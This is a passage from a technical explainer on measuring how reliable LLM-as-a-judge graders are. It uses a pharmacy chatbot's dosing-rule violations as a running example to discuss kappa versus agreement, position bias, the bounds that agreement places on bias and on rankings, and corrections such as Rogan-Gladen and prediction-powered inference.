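The two sides of such a comparison have to be alike. Suppose that each of the pharmacy's labellers errs on 5% of answers, at random and independently of the other labeller and the judge:

| Comparison | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller with another | 90.5% | 0.61 |
| Judge with one labeller | 90.1% | 0.58 |
| One labeller with the correct labels | 95.0% | 0.76 |
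| Judge with the correct labels | 94.5% | 0.74 |

The judge is slightly worse than a labeller by either standard. But it would look much better than a labeller if the pharmacy compared the judge's agreement with the correct labels (0.74) to the labellers' agreement with each other (0.61).

This mismatched comparison is easy to make because it is natural to test a judge against settled labels. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with the combined verdict of five experts, obtaining kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, and set these beside kappas between pairs of experts, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.91 across the three scores. This favours the judges, because a combined verdict normally contains fewer mistakes than one expert's. The paper also gives the fairer figures, with kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 between the judge and each expert.

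A judge can agree with a human labeller more often than two human labellers agree with each other, so the human–human figure is not an upper limit, though people sometimes treat it as one. In the pharmacy's case, a judge that was always right would agree with a single labeller 95% of the time, while two labellers agree only 90.5% of the time because both make mistakes. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, also rejects human agreement as an upper bound.

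A judge can agree with individual people at most as often as the majority verdict does, because no other verdict matches more of their votes. Zheng and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, excluding ties, the majority verdict agreed with individual people 90% of the time on the first question of each conversation. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, which was more often than people agreed with each other (81%) but still below the 90% limit.

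*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 studies and found something similar. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and can handle more than two raters. In the seven studies where people agreed least, their average alpha with each other was 0.28, and every model except the oldest scored 0.29 to 0.44 against the human labels. In the other seven, people averaged 0.61 and the same models scored 0.47 to 0.64.

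Matching people who barely agree with one another shows little about a judge's quality. In one study covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, the judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Results are more useful when clear and disputed cases are reported separately, because human disagreement can't explain a judge's errors on the clear ones. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the data. On that quarter, a judge giving yes/no verdicts matched the human label 93% of the time, and performance fell as the labellers agreed less.

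The alternative annotator test is a formal way to compare the judge with a human labeller when deciding whether to use the judge.

### A human baseline for 54 judges

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark for this comparison from 1,994 chatbot answers to questions with a known reference answer. Three trained annotators and 54 models scored each answer as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1).

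The first step kept the models whose scores correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 passed. The second step compared each model's average kappa with the three annotators to the annotators' average kappa with each other, which was 0.801. The researchers called a model "human-like" if its average was within one standard deviation of the annotators' average and "super-consistent" if it was more than one above. Of the 36 models, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent, so 27 passed both steps.

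Han and colleagues argue that correlation alone is not enough. They illustrate this with a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Their reasoning is sound, but the problem doesn't appear in their results. The 27 models that passed the second step are exactly the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the correlation cutoff in the first step from 0.80 to 0.825 would have produced the same list. This may be because a judge can't easily be consistently strict or lenient when it has only three possible scores and a reference answer to compare against.

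The line between human-like and super-consistent is also fragile. The standard deviation comes from just three pairs of annotators, and the paper recalculates the human average for each model. As a result, bagel-34b counts as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with 0.806. Han and colleagues leave open whether super-consistent models are more reliable than people or merely miss nuances, since a kappa above the human baseline could result from either.

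### The gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 judges on three benchmarks of paired answers. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred. JudgeBench has 350 items in which one answer is objectively correct, many of them in mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had a kappa 34 to 41 points below their agreement rate, which Norman and colleagues call exact match. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with an agreement rate of 85%. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate badly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad ones, and that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

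Their explanation is chance agreement. MT-Bench has three possible labels (first answer, second answer or tie), so they put chance agreement at about one third. But that doesn't produce the gap:

(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

Agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.48 only if chance agreement is 71%. The paper also states that a balanced mix of labels raises chance agreement, but a balanced mix lowers it.

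The missing piece is the treatment of ties. The paper's exact match leaves out every pair that people called a tie, but its one-third chance baseline belongs to a calculation that includes ties. Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench figures for GPT-4 both ways, which makes it possible to estimate the effect:

| First question of each conversation | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a person | 85% | 66% |
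| One person with another | 81% | 63% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 33% |
| Implied kappa, GPT-4 with a person | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Implied kappa, one person with another | 0.62 | about 0.45 |

With ties included, GPT-4's implied kappa is 0.49, almost the same as the value Norman and colleagues report for a judge with 85% agreement. Of the 36 points between 85% and 0.49, 19 come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance. So roughly half the gap arises because the 85% excludes ties and the kappa includes them. This is an estimate, since the judges differ and Zheng and colleagues also left out pairs that only GPT-4 called a tie. Results on RewardBench support it. Every pair there has a winner, so only the correction for chance should separate agreement from kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 95.6% implies a kappa of 0.91 if chance agreement is 50%, and the paper reports 0.90.

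A judge's kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench is only "moderate" on the usual scale, but the human row shows that two people reach about 0.45 with each other on the same task. Much of the judge's shortfall from perfect agreement therefore reflects how often people disagree about which answer is better, especially about what counts as a tie. The paper's advice to report kappa beside agreement is still good, as long as both cover the same answers and the report explains how it handled ties.

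The same compression affects the rankings. All 21 judges have kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, and neighbours in the ranking are typically less than one point apart, so some of the movement between benchmarks is probably noise, but not all of it is. On JudgeBench the kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench, with 0.47, to twentieth on JudgeBench, with 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Agreeing with people's preferences and recognising a correct proof are different skills. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models might do better on JudgeBench without that restriction.

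### Position bias and repeatability

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, and even people could not always tell the answers apart. Many newer judges do much better on ordinary pairs. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs and 2% of JudgeBench pairs.

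That percentage is the flip rate. Position bias is a separate measure. Norman and colleagues show the judge every pair in both orders and define position bias as the distance between one half and the share of wins that go to the answer shown first. A judge can have a high flip rate but little position bias if its flips favour the first position about as often as the second. Minimax M2.7, for example, flipped on 18% of MT-Bench pairs but had a position bias of only 0.02. Such a judge is still unreliable on individual pairs.

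Test–retest reliability measures whether a judge repeats its verdicts when it grades the same material again. Low reliability limits accuracy. If two runs of the pharmacy's judge disagreed on 10% of answers, one run would be wrong on each of those answers, so the judge's average agreement with the labels could not exceed 95%. But high reliability does not guarantee accuracy, as the two repeatable but order-sensitive judges in the study by Norman and colleagues showed. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of all the judges, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but also the largest position bias, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of 0.002.

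The usual remedy for position bias is to run each pair of answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times, and otherwise record a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls and produces more ties, so anyone reporting an agreement rate has to state how it counts them.

Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a minimum protocol for anyone about to use a judge:

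1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside the agreement rate, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times with the model's randomness setting at zero and stored responses switched off.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

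The protocol suits general-purpose judges that compare pairs of answers. The pharmacy's judge grades one answer at a time, so there is no answer order to swap, and good results on two public benchmarks would be weak evidence of how well it grades answers about doses. Repeated runs are still worthwhile. The pharmacy should use sensitivity and specificity from its own 400 answers as the main figures, with their intervals, because kappa would change with the violation rate even if the judge did not.

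## How much error a given level of agreement allows

The agreement rate limits how large the judge bias can be but doesn't determine its exact value. Each false alarm raises the judge's count of violations by one, and each missed violation lowers it by one, so the bias is the number of false alarms minus the number of misses, divided by the number of outputs. The disagreement rate is the sum of the same two numbers, divided by the number of outputs. The difference between two counts can't exceed their sum, so the bias can't exceed the disagreement rate in either direction.

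In the running example, the judge disagrees with the human labels on 18 + 4 = 22 of the 400 answers, or 5.5%, and its bias is (18 − 4) / 400, or 3.5 points. If all 22 mistakes had been false alarms, the judge would have flagged 62 answers, or 15.5%. If all 22 had been misses, it would have flagged 18 answers, or 4.5%. The agreement rate is 94.5% in all three cases.

Some judges come close to the limit. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, so the bias could be at most 11.7 points. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, often because it was stricter about correct but incomplete answers, and did the reverse in only 0.9%. It therefore gave GPT-4o a score of 62.1%, while people gave it 72.0%, a bias of −9.9 points.

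The bias can also change a lot while agreement stays about the same. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge graded answers to questions about videos, with example verdicts in its prompt. When half or fewer of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. When most were acceptances, it rose to 29.5 points above the human rate on one dataset and 19.5 points above on the other. Kappa was about 0.2 on both, no better than with balanced examples, so it did not show which prompt produced an accurate score.

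### How the bias depends on the base rate

Anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the bias instead of only limiting it. False alarms occur only among clean outputs and misses only among violations, so:

bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) − (1 − sensitivity) × base rate

For the pharmacy this is 0.05 × 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.035. Here is the same judge at other base rates, with the disagreement rate for comparison:

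| Base rate | Share the judge flags | Bias | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | +4.85 points | 5.05% |
| 10% | 13.5% | +3.5 points | 5.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 47.5% | −2.5 points | 7.5% |
| 90% | 81.5% | −8.5 points | 9.5% |

The bias comes closest to its limit at the top and bottom of the table, where nearly all the outputs are of one kind and so are nearly all the mistakes. It changes sign when the base rate equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, which here is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one third. At that base rate, the judge still gets 6.7% of its verdicts wrong.

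*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) contains a real example with a low base rate. People labelled 146 of 5,000 chatbot responses (2.9%) as harmful. An automated grader made 233 false alarms and missed 76 harmful responses, so it agreed with people about whether a response was harmful 93.8% of the time, almost as often as the pharmacy's judge. Yet it flagged 303 responses as harmful, more than twice as many as people did.

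Because the bias changes with the base rate, it distorts trends as well as totals. If the pharmacy improves its chatbot and the true violation rate halves from 10% to 5%, the share that the judge flags falls from 13.5% to 9.25%, a drop of less than a third.

### Reporting one model's score

A single model's score can be off by at most the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. If the judge flags 13.5% of the test set and disagrees with people on 5.5% of it, the true violation rate is between 8% and 19%.

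A range this wide is enough for some decisions. Suppose the pharmacy would take its chatbot offline if more than 3% of the answers broke the rule. It doesn't need to know the judge's bias, because at least 8% of the answers break the rule even if all the judge's mistakes are false alarms. But if the threshold were 10%, the pharmacy couldn't tell from the range whether to take the chatbot offline.

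The agreement rate is an estimate, and its 95% interval runs from about 92% to 96%. If agreement were 92%, the bias could be as large as 8 points and the true rate could be from 5.5% to 21.5%, so the chatbot would still fail the 3% test. The calculation also assumes that the judge disagrees with people as often on the test set as on the reference set, which is reasonable because both are random draws from the same source.

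### Ranking two models

Suppose the pharmacy wants to know whether a newer model breaks the rule less often than the old one. Comparing two models is riskier than scoring one because the judge can err in opposite directions on them. Say the old model breaks the rule in 20% of its answers and the new one in 10%, and the judge agrees with people on 94.5% of the answers from each. If all the judge's mistakes on the old model are misses, it flags 14.5% of that model's answers. If all its mistakes on the new model are false alarms, it flags 15.5%, and the new model wrongly looks worse.

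Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove the general result in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. A judge that agrees with the human labels at rate r on every model is guaranteed to order two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). For the pharmacy's judge, that threshold is 11 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so the researchers conclude that a guarantee would normally require agreement above 99% on each model.

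This is a worst case, and a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity on both models does much better. The gap it measures is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.85 for the pharmacy's judge. If the two models break the rule in 10% and 8% of their answers, the judge flags 13.5% and 11.8%, so it measures a true gap of 2 points as 1.7. With enough outputs, the judge ranks the two models correctly however small the true gap is.

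Under these conditions even a poor judge can rank models. Dorner and colleagues showed this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by simulating a judge that had the right answer to only 60% of the questions and picked a random wrong answer to the rest. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly. With four options per question, such a judge shrinks differences between models to a little under half their true size, which makes them harder to detect but doesn't reverse them.

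Real judges rarely have the same error rates on different models. Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations from both of the pharmacy's models, but its specificity is 98% on the old model and 95% on the new one. This could happen if the new model mentions pack sizes and opening hours more often and the judge mistakes some of these numbers for doses.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 10% | 8% |
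| Correct flags, as a share of all answers | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| False alarms, as a share of all answers | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| Share the judge flags | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Agreement rate | 97.2% | 94.6% |

The new model is better but looks worse, even though the judge agrees with people at least as often on each model as it did in the original example. Even a smaller drop in specificity, from 95% on the old model to about 93.2% on the new one, would make the two appear equally good. The pharmacy's reference set only places specificity between 92% and 97%, so a check of that size could easily miss the difference.

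Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, expresses this as an identity in which the error in a measured difference equals one model's bias minus the other's. A large bias doesn't affect the comparison if it is the same for both models, but small unequal biases can reverse the order of two models that are close. Even with equal sensitivity and specificity, the biases differ slightly when the base rates differ. In the example with violation rates of 10% and 8%, the biases are 3.5 and 3.8 points, so the measured gap is 0.3 points too small. A simple sufficient condition for ranking the models correctly, also from Dorner and colleagues, is that every model's bias is less than half the smallest gap between any two models. To meet this condition for two models 2 points apart, the pharmacy would need a bias below 1 point on each.

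### How often comparisons go wrong

Crayton tested the problem on comparisons between prompts instead of between models. Six models answered 180 questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists, under several kinds of prompt. Fixed rules and a language-model judge together then marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, these automatic labels matched a reference rater's 92.4% of the time, but the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one kind of prompt to 33.3% for another. Each kind had only 48 responses, and a statistical test could not rule out that the true rates were equal.

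A second sample of 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. According to the automatic labels, telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. The reference rater's labels showed a rise of only 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Two other comparisons went in the same direction under both sets of labels. But the reference rater was itself a language model, so the study measures disagreement between automated graders rather than error against human labels.

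*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When Mistral Large judged biology answers from two small models, its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, which is not clearly better than guessing. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma 3. On mathematics, Mistral Large's J differed less between the two models, at 0.52 and 0.40. Yet its raw verdicts ranked them in the wrong order, 4.6 points apart, when their true accuracies differed by 0.3 points.

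Current judges also make ranking errors when the gaps are larger. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* ranked six older models by their human win rates in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. It then ranked the models by each judge's verdicts on 100 random subsets of the same data. GPT-4.1 reproduced the whole human ranking in 86 subsets, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7 and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

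Gemini 3 Flash did not reproduce the human ranking on any of the 100 subsets, but its error was small. Its rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.867 with the human one, which is the value for six models when exactly one pair is in the wrong order. Since no ranking was perfect, each must have swapped a single pair of neighbours. Even the closest neighbours in the human ranking were about 6 points apart. The subsets overlapped heavily, so the 100 failures amount to one persistent error, but such persistence is typical of bias.

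Changing the judge can also change which model ranks first. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges scored the same set of models on MT-Bench, and three different models came first depending on the judge. A Qwen model tied for first place when it judged itself but came last in the consensus of all five. Because that consensus is not a human ranking, the study shows how much the order varies between judges but can't establish which judge was right.

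### A judge weaker than the models it ranks

A judge that is worse at the task than the models it grades can rank them in exactly the reverse order. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes/no questions when the judge grades against its own answers and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does.

Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets 5 more right while B gets 15 more. Both models match the judge on the 80, but on the other 20 a model matches it only by being wrong too. Model A is wrong on 15 of them, so the judge gives it 95 points. Model B is wrong on only 5, so it gets 85. A model loses a point for every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

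Having more than two options weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. At that rate, the order would still be reversed, because model A would match the judge on 9 of its 15 mistakes and score 89, while model B would match it on 3 of its 5 and score 83.

The proposition depends on the better models being right everywhere the judge is, which is never exactly true. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that it mostly holds among real classifiers, and they demonstrate the effect twice on MMLU. In the first demonstration, they used the answers of GPT-4, which is 84% accurate on the test, to grade Claude Sonnet and several artificial versions of it. They made these versions by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers, so each was certainly better than the original. Grading with GPT-4's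 answers still heavily distorted the ranking.

The second demonstration used real models. Llama 3 70B, with an accuracy of 79%, judged the ten models that led a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. The ranking changed substantially, though it was not fully reversed. An agreement rate of 79% would guarantee the order only of models more than 42 points apart, so it could not guarantee the order of any of these ten.

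The models in these demonstrations are old, but the same problem can occur with newer ones when a judge must be able to do the task to grade it. The pharmacy's judge needs no medical knowledge to detect that an answer specifies a dose, so a weaker model could grade a stronger one quite well. If the rule were that dosing information must be correct, the judge would need the same knowledge as the chatbot, and it might mark down a better chatbot for correct answers beyond the judge's own knowledge.

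### Trusting a single verdict

If the pharmacy acts on individual verdicts, for instance by blocking every flagged answer, it needs to know how many of the flags are correct. In the reference set, 18 of the 54 flags (one in three) are false alarms. The judge is wrong far less often when it clears an answer, since only 4 of the 346 cleared answers are violations.

Flags become much less reliable when violations are rare. At a base rate of 1%, the judge flags 90 of the 100 violations in 10,000 answers, but also 495 of the 9,900 clean answers, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. To get half its flags right at this base rate, with the same sensitivity, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

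A judge with low bias can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. A program that flagged 10% of the pharmacy's answers at random would produce, on average, as many false alarms as misses, so its total would be correct and its bias would be zero. But 90% of its flags would be wrong. If violations made up 1% of the answers and the program flagged 1% at random, it would agree with the human labels 98% of the time, and 99% of its flags would be wrong. Dorner and colleagues use this construction to prove that a judge can have zero bias and almost any level of agreement even when its verdicts contain no information about the true labels.

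In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 77% of the grader's flags were false alarms, and the grader missed more than half of the harmful responses. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report a more extreme case from a company that makes AI tools for education. Only 0.6% of the flags from its automated judges were correct, so analysts spent most of their time on false alarms. The company then ran each judge several times and kept a flag only if every run agreed. It also chose a judge model separately for each criterion and made the rubrics more lenient.

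These changes raised the share of correct flags to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of severe failures. That set included no milder failures, so it can't show how many of those the judges now miss. Requiring every run to agree will usually lower sensitivity.

### What narrows the worst case

The limits on a score and on a ranking both assume the worst about how the judge's errors are distributed. A reference set lets the pharmacy count false alarms and misses separately. It can then replace a limit of 5.5 points in either direction with an estimated error of 3.5 points upwards, and use that estimate to correct the score.

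Even a rough idea of the base rate helps, because a judge can't miss more violations than there are. Suppose the pharmacy knew that at most 1% of its answers were violations and that the judge disagreed with people on 5.5%. Misses could then account for at most 1 point of the disagreement, and false alarms would make up the rest, so the judge would overstate the violation rate by 3.5 to 5.5 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses this kind of knowledge directly. It builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

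To rank the two models, the pharmacy needs to know whether the judge makes the same errors on both. That requires human labels for answers from each model, preferably to the same questions, as Crayton recommends. Suppose the labels show that the judge's sensitivity is equal on the two models and its specificity differs by at most 1 point. Unequal false alarms could then shift the measured gap by at most about 0.9 points, so the judge would still rank the models correctly if the true gap were 2 points.

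Showing this takes a lot of human labels. To estimate the difference in specificity to within 1 point either way, the pharmacy would need to label about 4,000 answers from each model, of which roughly 3,650 would be clean, assuming the two samples were independent. With that many labels, it could usually tell the two models apart without a judge.

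## Correcting the judge's score and giving it a confidence interval

The pharmacy's judge flags 13.5% of the 10,000 answers in the test set. To estimate the true violation rate, the pharmacy can use the 400 labelled answers to measure how often the judge errs and in which direction. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the flagged rate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity, while prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the judge's bias, as measured on the labelled answers. Both methods give 10% here, but they have different margins of error and fail under different conditions.

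### Working backwards from the error rates

The share of answers that a judge flags depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate. The pharmacy has measured everything in that equation except the base rate, so it can solve for it:

base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%

The judge would flag 5% of answers even if all of them were clean, so we subtract 5 points from its flag rate, which leaves 8.5%. Each extra point of violations raises the flag rate by only 0.85 points, so the last step divides by 0.85, which is Youden's J. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Chungpa Lee and colleagues, recommends it for language-model judges.

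Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the numerator. With a J of 0.85, a 1-point error becomes 1.2 points. In Fiedler's study, one judge had a J of only 0.09 on a model's biology answers, where the same error would become 11 points. A judge with a J of zero flags violations and clean answers equally often, so no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts. The formula can also give an impossible rate, such as −1.2% if the pharmacy's judge flagged only 4% of the answers. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%.

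### Subtracting the measured bias

PPI subtracts the 3.5-point bias measured on the reference set from the share flagged in the test set, which gives 13.5% − 3.5% = 10%. This correction doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the reference set is a random sample from the same source as the test set.

A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone would be. To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ (lambda), that determines how much the judge counts:

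corrected rate = human rate in the reference set + λ × (share flagged in the test set − share flagged in the reference set)

When λ is 0, the formula uses only the human labels, and when λ is 1, it is plain PPI. Rogan-Gladen fits the same equation with λ equal to 1/J, which is 1.18 for the pharmacy's judge.

All the methods give 10% in the running example because the judge flags 13.5% of both sets. In practice, the two percentages would differ a little by chance. If the judge had flagged 15% of the test set instead, Rogan-Gladen would give 11.8%, plain PPI would give 11.5%, and PPI++ would give 10.9% with the best weight for this judge, 0.63.

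The weight of 0.63 comes from the confusion table. Of the 54 answers that the judge flagged, 36 were violations (66.7%), compared with 4 of the 346 it cleared (1.2%). A flagged answer is therefore 65.5 percentage points more likely to be a violation than a cleared one, so each extra flag should count as about 0.655 of a violation. Plain PPI counts it as one violation, and Rogan-Gladen counts it as 1.18. The formula multiplies 0.655 by 10,000/10,400 because the test set is also a finite sample, which gives 0.63. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive this weight and show that no other method can be more precise in large samples when the verdicts are yes or no and the reference set is a random draw.

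### Five intervals for the same example

A 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the estimate's variance. In the formulas below, p is the share flagged (0.135), b the base rate (0.10), n the size of the test set (10,000) and m the size of the reference set (400), which contains 40 violations and 360 clean answers. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is r, and r² is 0.557.

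| Method | Variance | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | p(1 − p)/n | 13.5% ± 0.7 | 12.8% to 14.2% |
| Human labels alone | b(1 − b)/m | 10% ± 2.9 | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| Rogan-Gladen | [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/360 + b² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/40] / J² | 10% ± 2.7 | 7.3% to 12.7% |
| PPI | p(1 − p)/n + (disagreement rate − bias²)/m | 10% ± 2.4 | 7.6% to 12.4% |
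| PPI++ | b(1 − b)/m × [1 − r² × n/(n + m)] | 10% ± 2.0 | 8.0% to 12.0% |

For PPI, the variance is 0.135 × 0.865/10,000 + (0.055 − 0.035²)/400 = 0.000146. The standard error is the square root, 0.0121, and 1.96 times that is 2.4 points.

The uncorrected judge has the narrowest interval, but the true rate lies well outside it. Each correction gives a wider interval that contains the true rate. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 labels rather than the 10,000 verdicts. Having the judge grade another 90,000 answers would barely change the Rogan-Gladen margin of 2.7 points, but the margin would shrink to 0.8 if the pharmacy knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly.

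The variance formulas are approximations that work best with many labels of both kinds. To make the Rogan-Gladen interval more reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and adjust the share flagged similarly. In the example, this widens the margin from 2.7 to 2.9 points.

For other quantities, such as a median score, a team can use the bootstrap instead of working out a formula. The team repeatedly draws 400 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled answers from its data, with replacement, and calculates the corrected figure each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) found that this gave intervals about as wide as PPI's, and that tuning the weight narrowed both.

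### How the corrections performed in tests

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It graded 1,000 outputs, and another 200 outputs had human labels. They set the true rate to 21 values from 0% to 100% and ran each case 10,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in about 95% of runs. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled. The Rogan-Gladen intervals contained the true rate in close to 95% of runs at every value tested.

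They then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six older models on Chatbot Arena, treating people's votes as the truth. In each of 100 random splits, 10% of the comparisons served as the reference set. The correction moved the average bias towards zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. Where other judges' raw verdicts had distorted the order of the models, the correction brought it closer to the human ranking.

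Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is more precise still. The weights give an intuition for the proof. An estimate's variance rises as its weight moves away from the best weight, which is never above 1. PPI uses a weight of exactly 1 and Rogan-Gladen always uses 1 or more, so PPI is always at least as close to the best weight.

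How much the methods' intervals differ in width depends on the judge's accuracy. In simulations with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, Chen and colleagues found that PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. With the worst judge, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. For the pharmacy's much better judge, they are about 1.4 times as wide.

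The same paper also used newer Chatbot Arena data, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judging Claude Opus 4 against three other models. Both were poor at predicting people's votes, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. Each matchup had 414 to 494 comparisons, of which 10% served as the reference set. These are the results for 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits:

| Method | Share of intervals containing the true win rate | Average width |
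|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on judge and matchup | not comparable |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | close to 90% | 27 to 30 points |

An interval 76 points wide is valid but too wide to be useful. Even the PPI++ intervals are no better than ignoring the judge, since 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide. The uncorrected score did well only when the judge's mistakes happened to cancel out. On the matchup with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2's intervals nearly always contained the true win rate, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

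### Which labels narrow the interval

About three quarters of the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate in the running example comes from uncertainty about specificity, even though the pharmacy knows specificity more precisely than sensitivity. An error in the specificity estimate matters more because it affects the 90% of answers that are clean, while an error in the sensitivity estimate affects only the 10% that are violations.

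Lee and colleagues turn this into a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of output. A team first labels a pilot set with about ten outputs of each kind to get rough error rates, then aims for this ratio:

clean outputs / violations = (1/share flagged − 1) × √(false-alarm rate / miss rate)

For the pharmacy, the ratio is 6.4 × 0.71 = 4.5, which means 328 clean answers and 72 violations. In the paper's simulations, the rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split. The pharmacy's margin would also be smaller, at 2.7 points under the rule compared with 3.3 with 200 labels of each kind. But the random draw of 360 clean answers and 40 violations also gives 2.7, so the pharmacy would gain nothing by following the rule.

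The pharmacy would also struggle to follow the rule, because nobody knows which answers are violations until someone has labelled them. Finding 72 violations by labelling random answers would take about 720 labels, and the pharmacy would do better to use all 720. The rule is more useful to a team that already has a stock of known violations and clean outputs. A reference set built from that stock suits Rogan-Gladen, which measures the two error rates separately. PPI can't use it without weights, because its mix of violations and clean outputs differs from the test set's.

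### When the reference set has a different base rate

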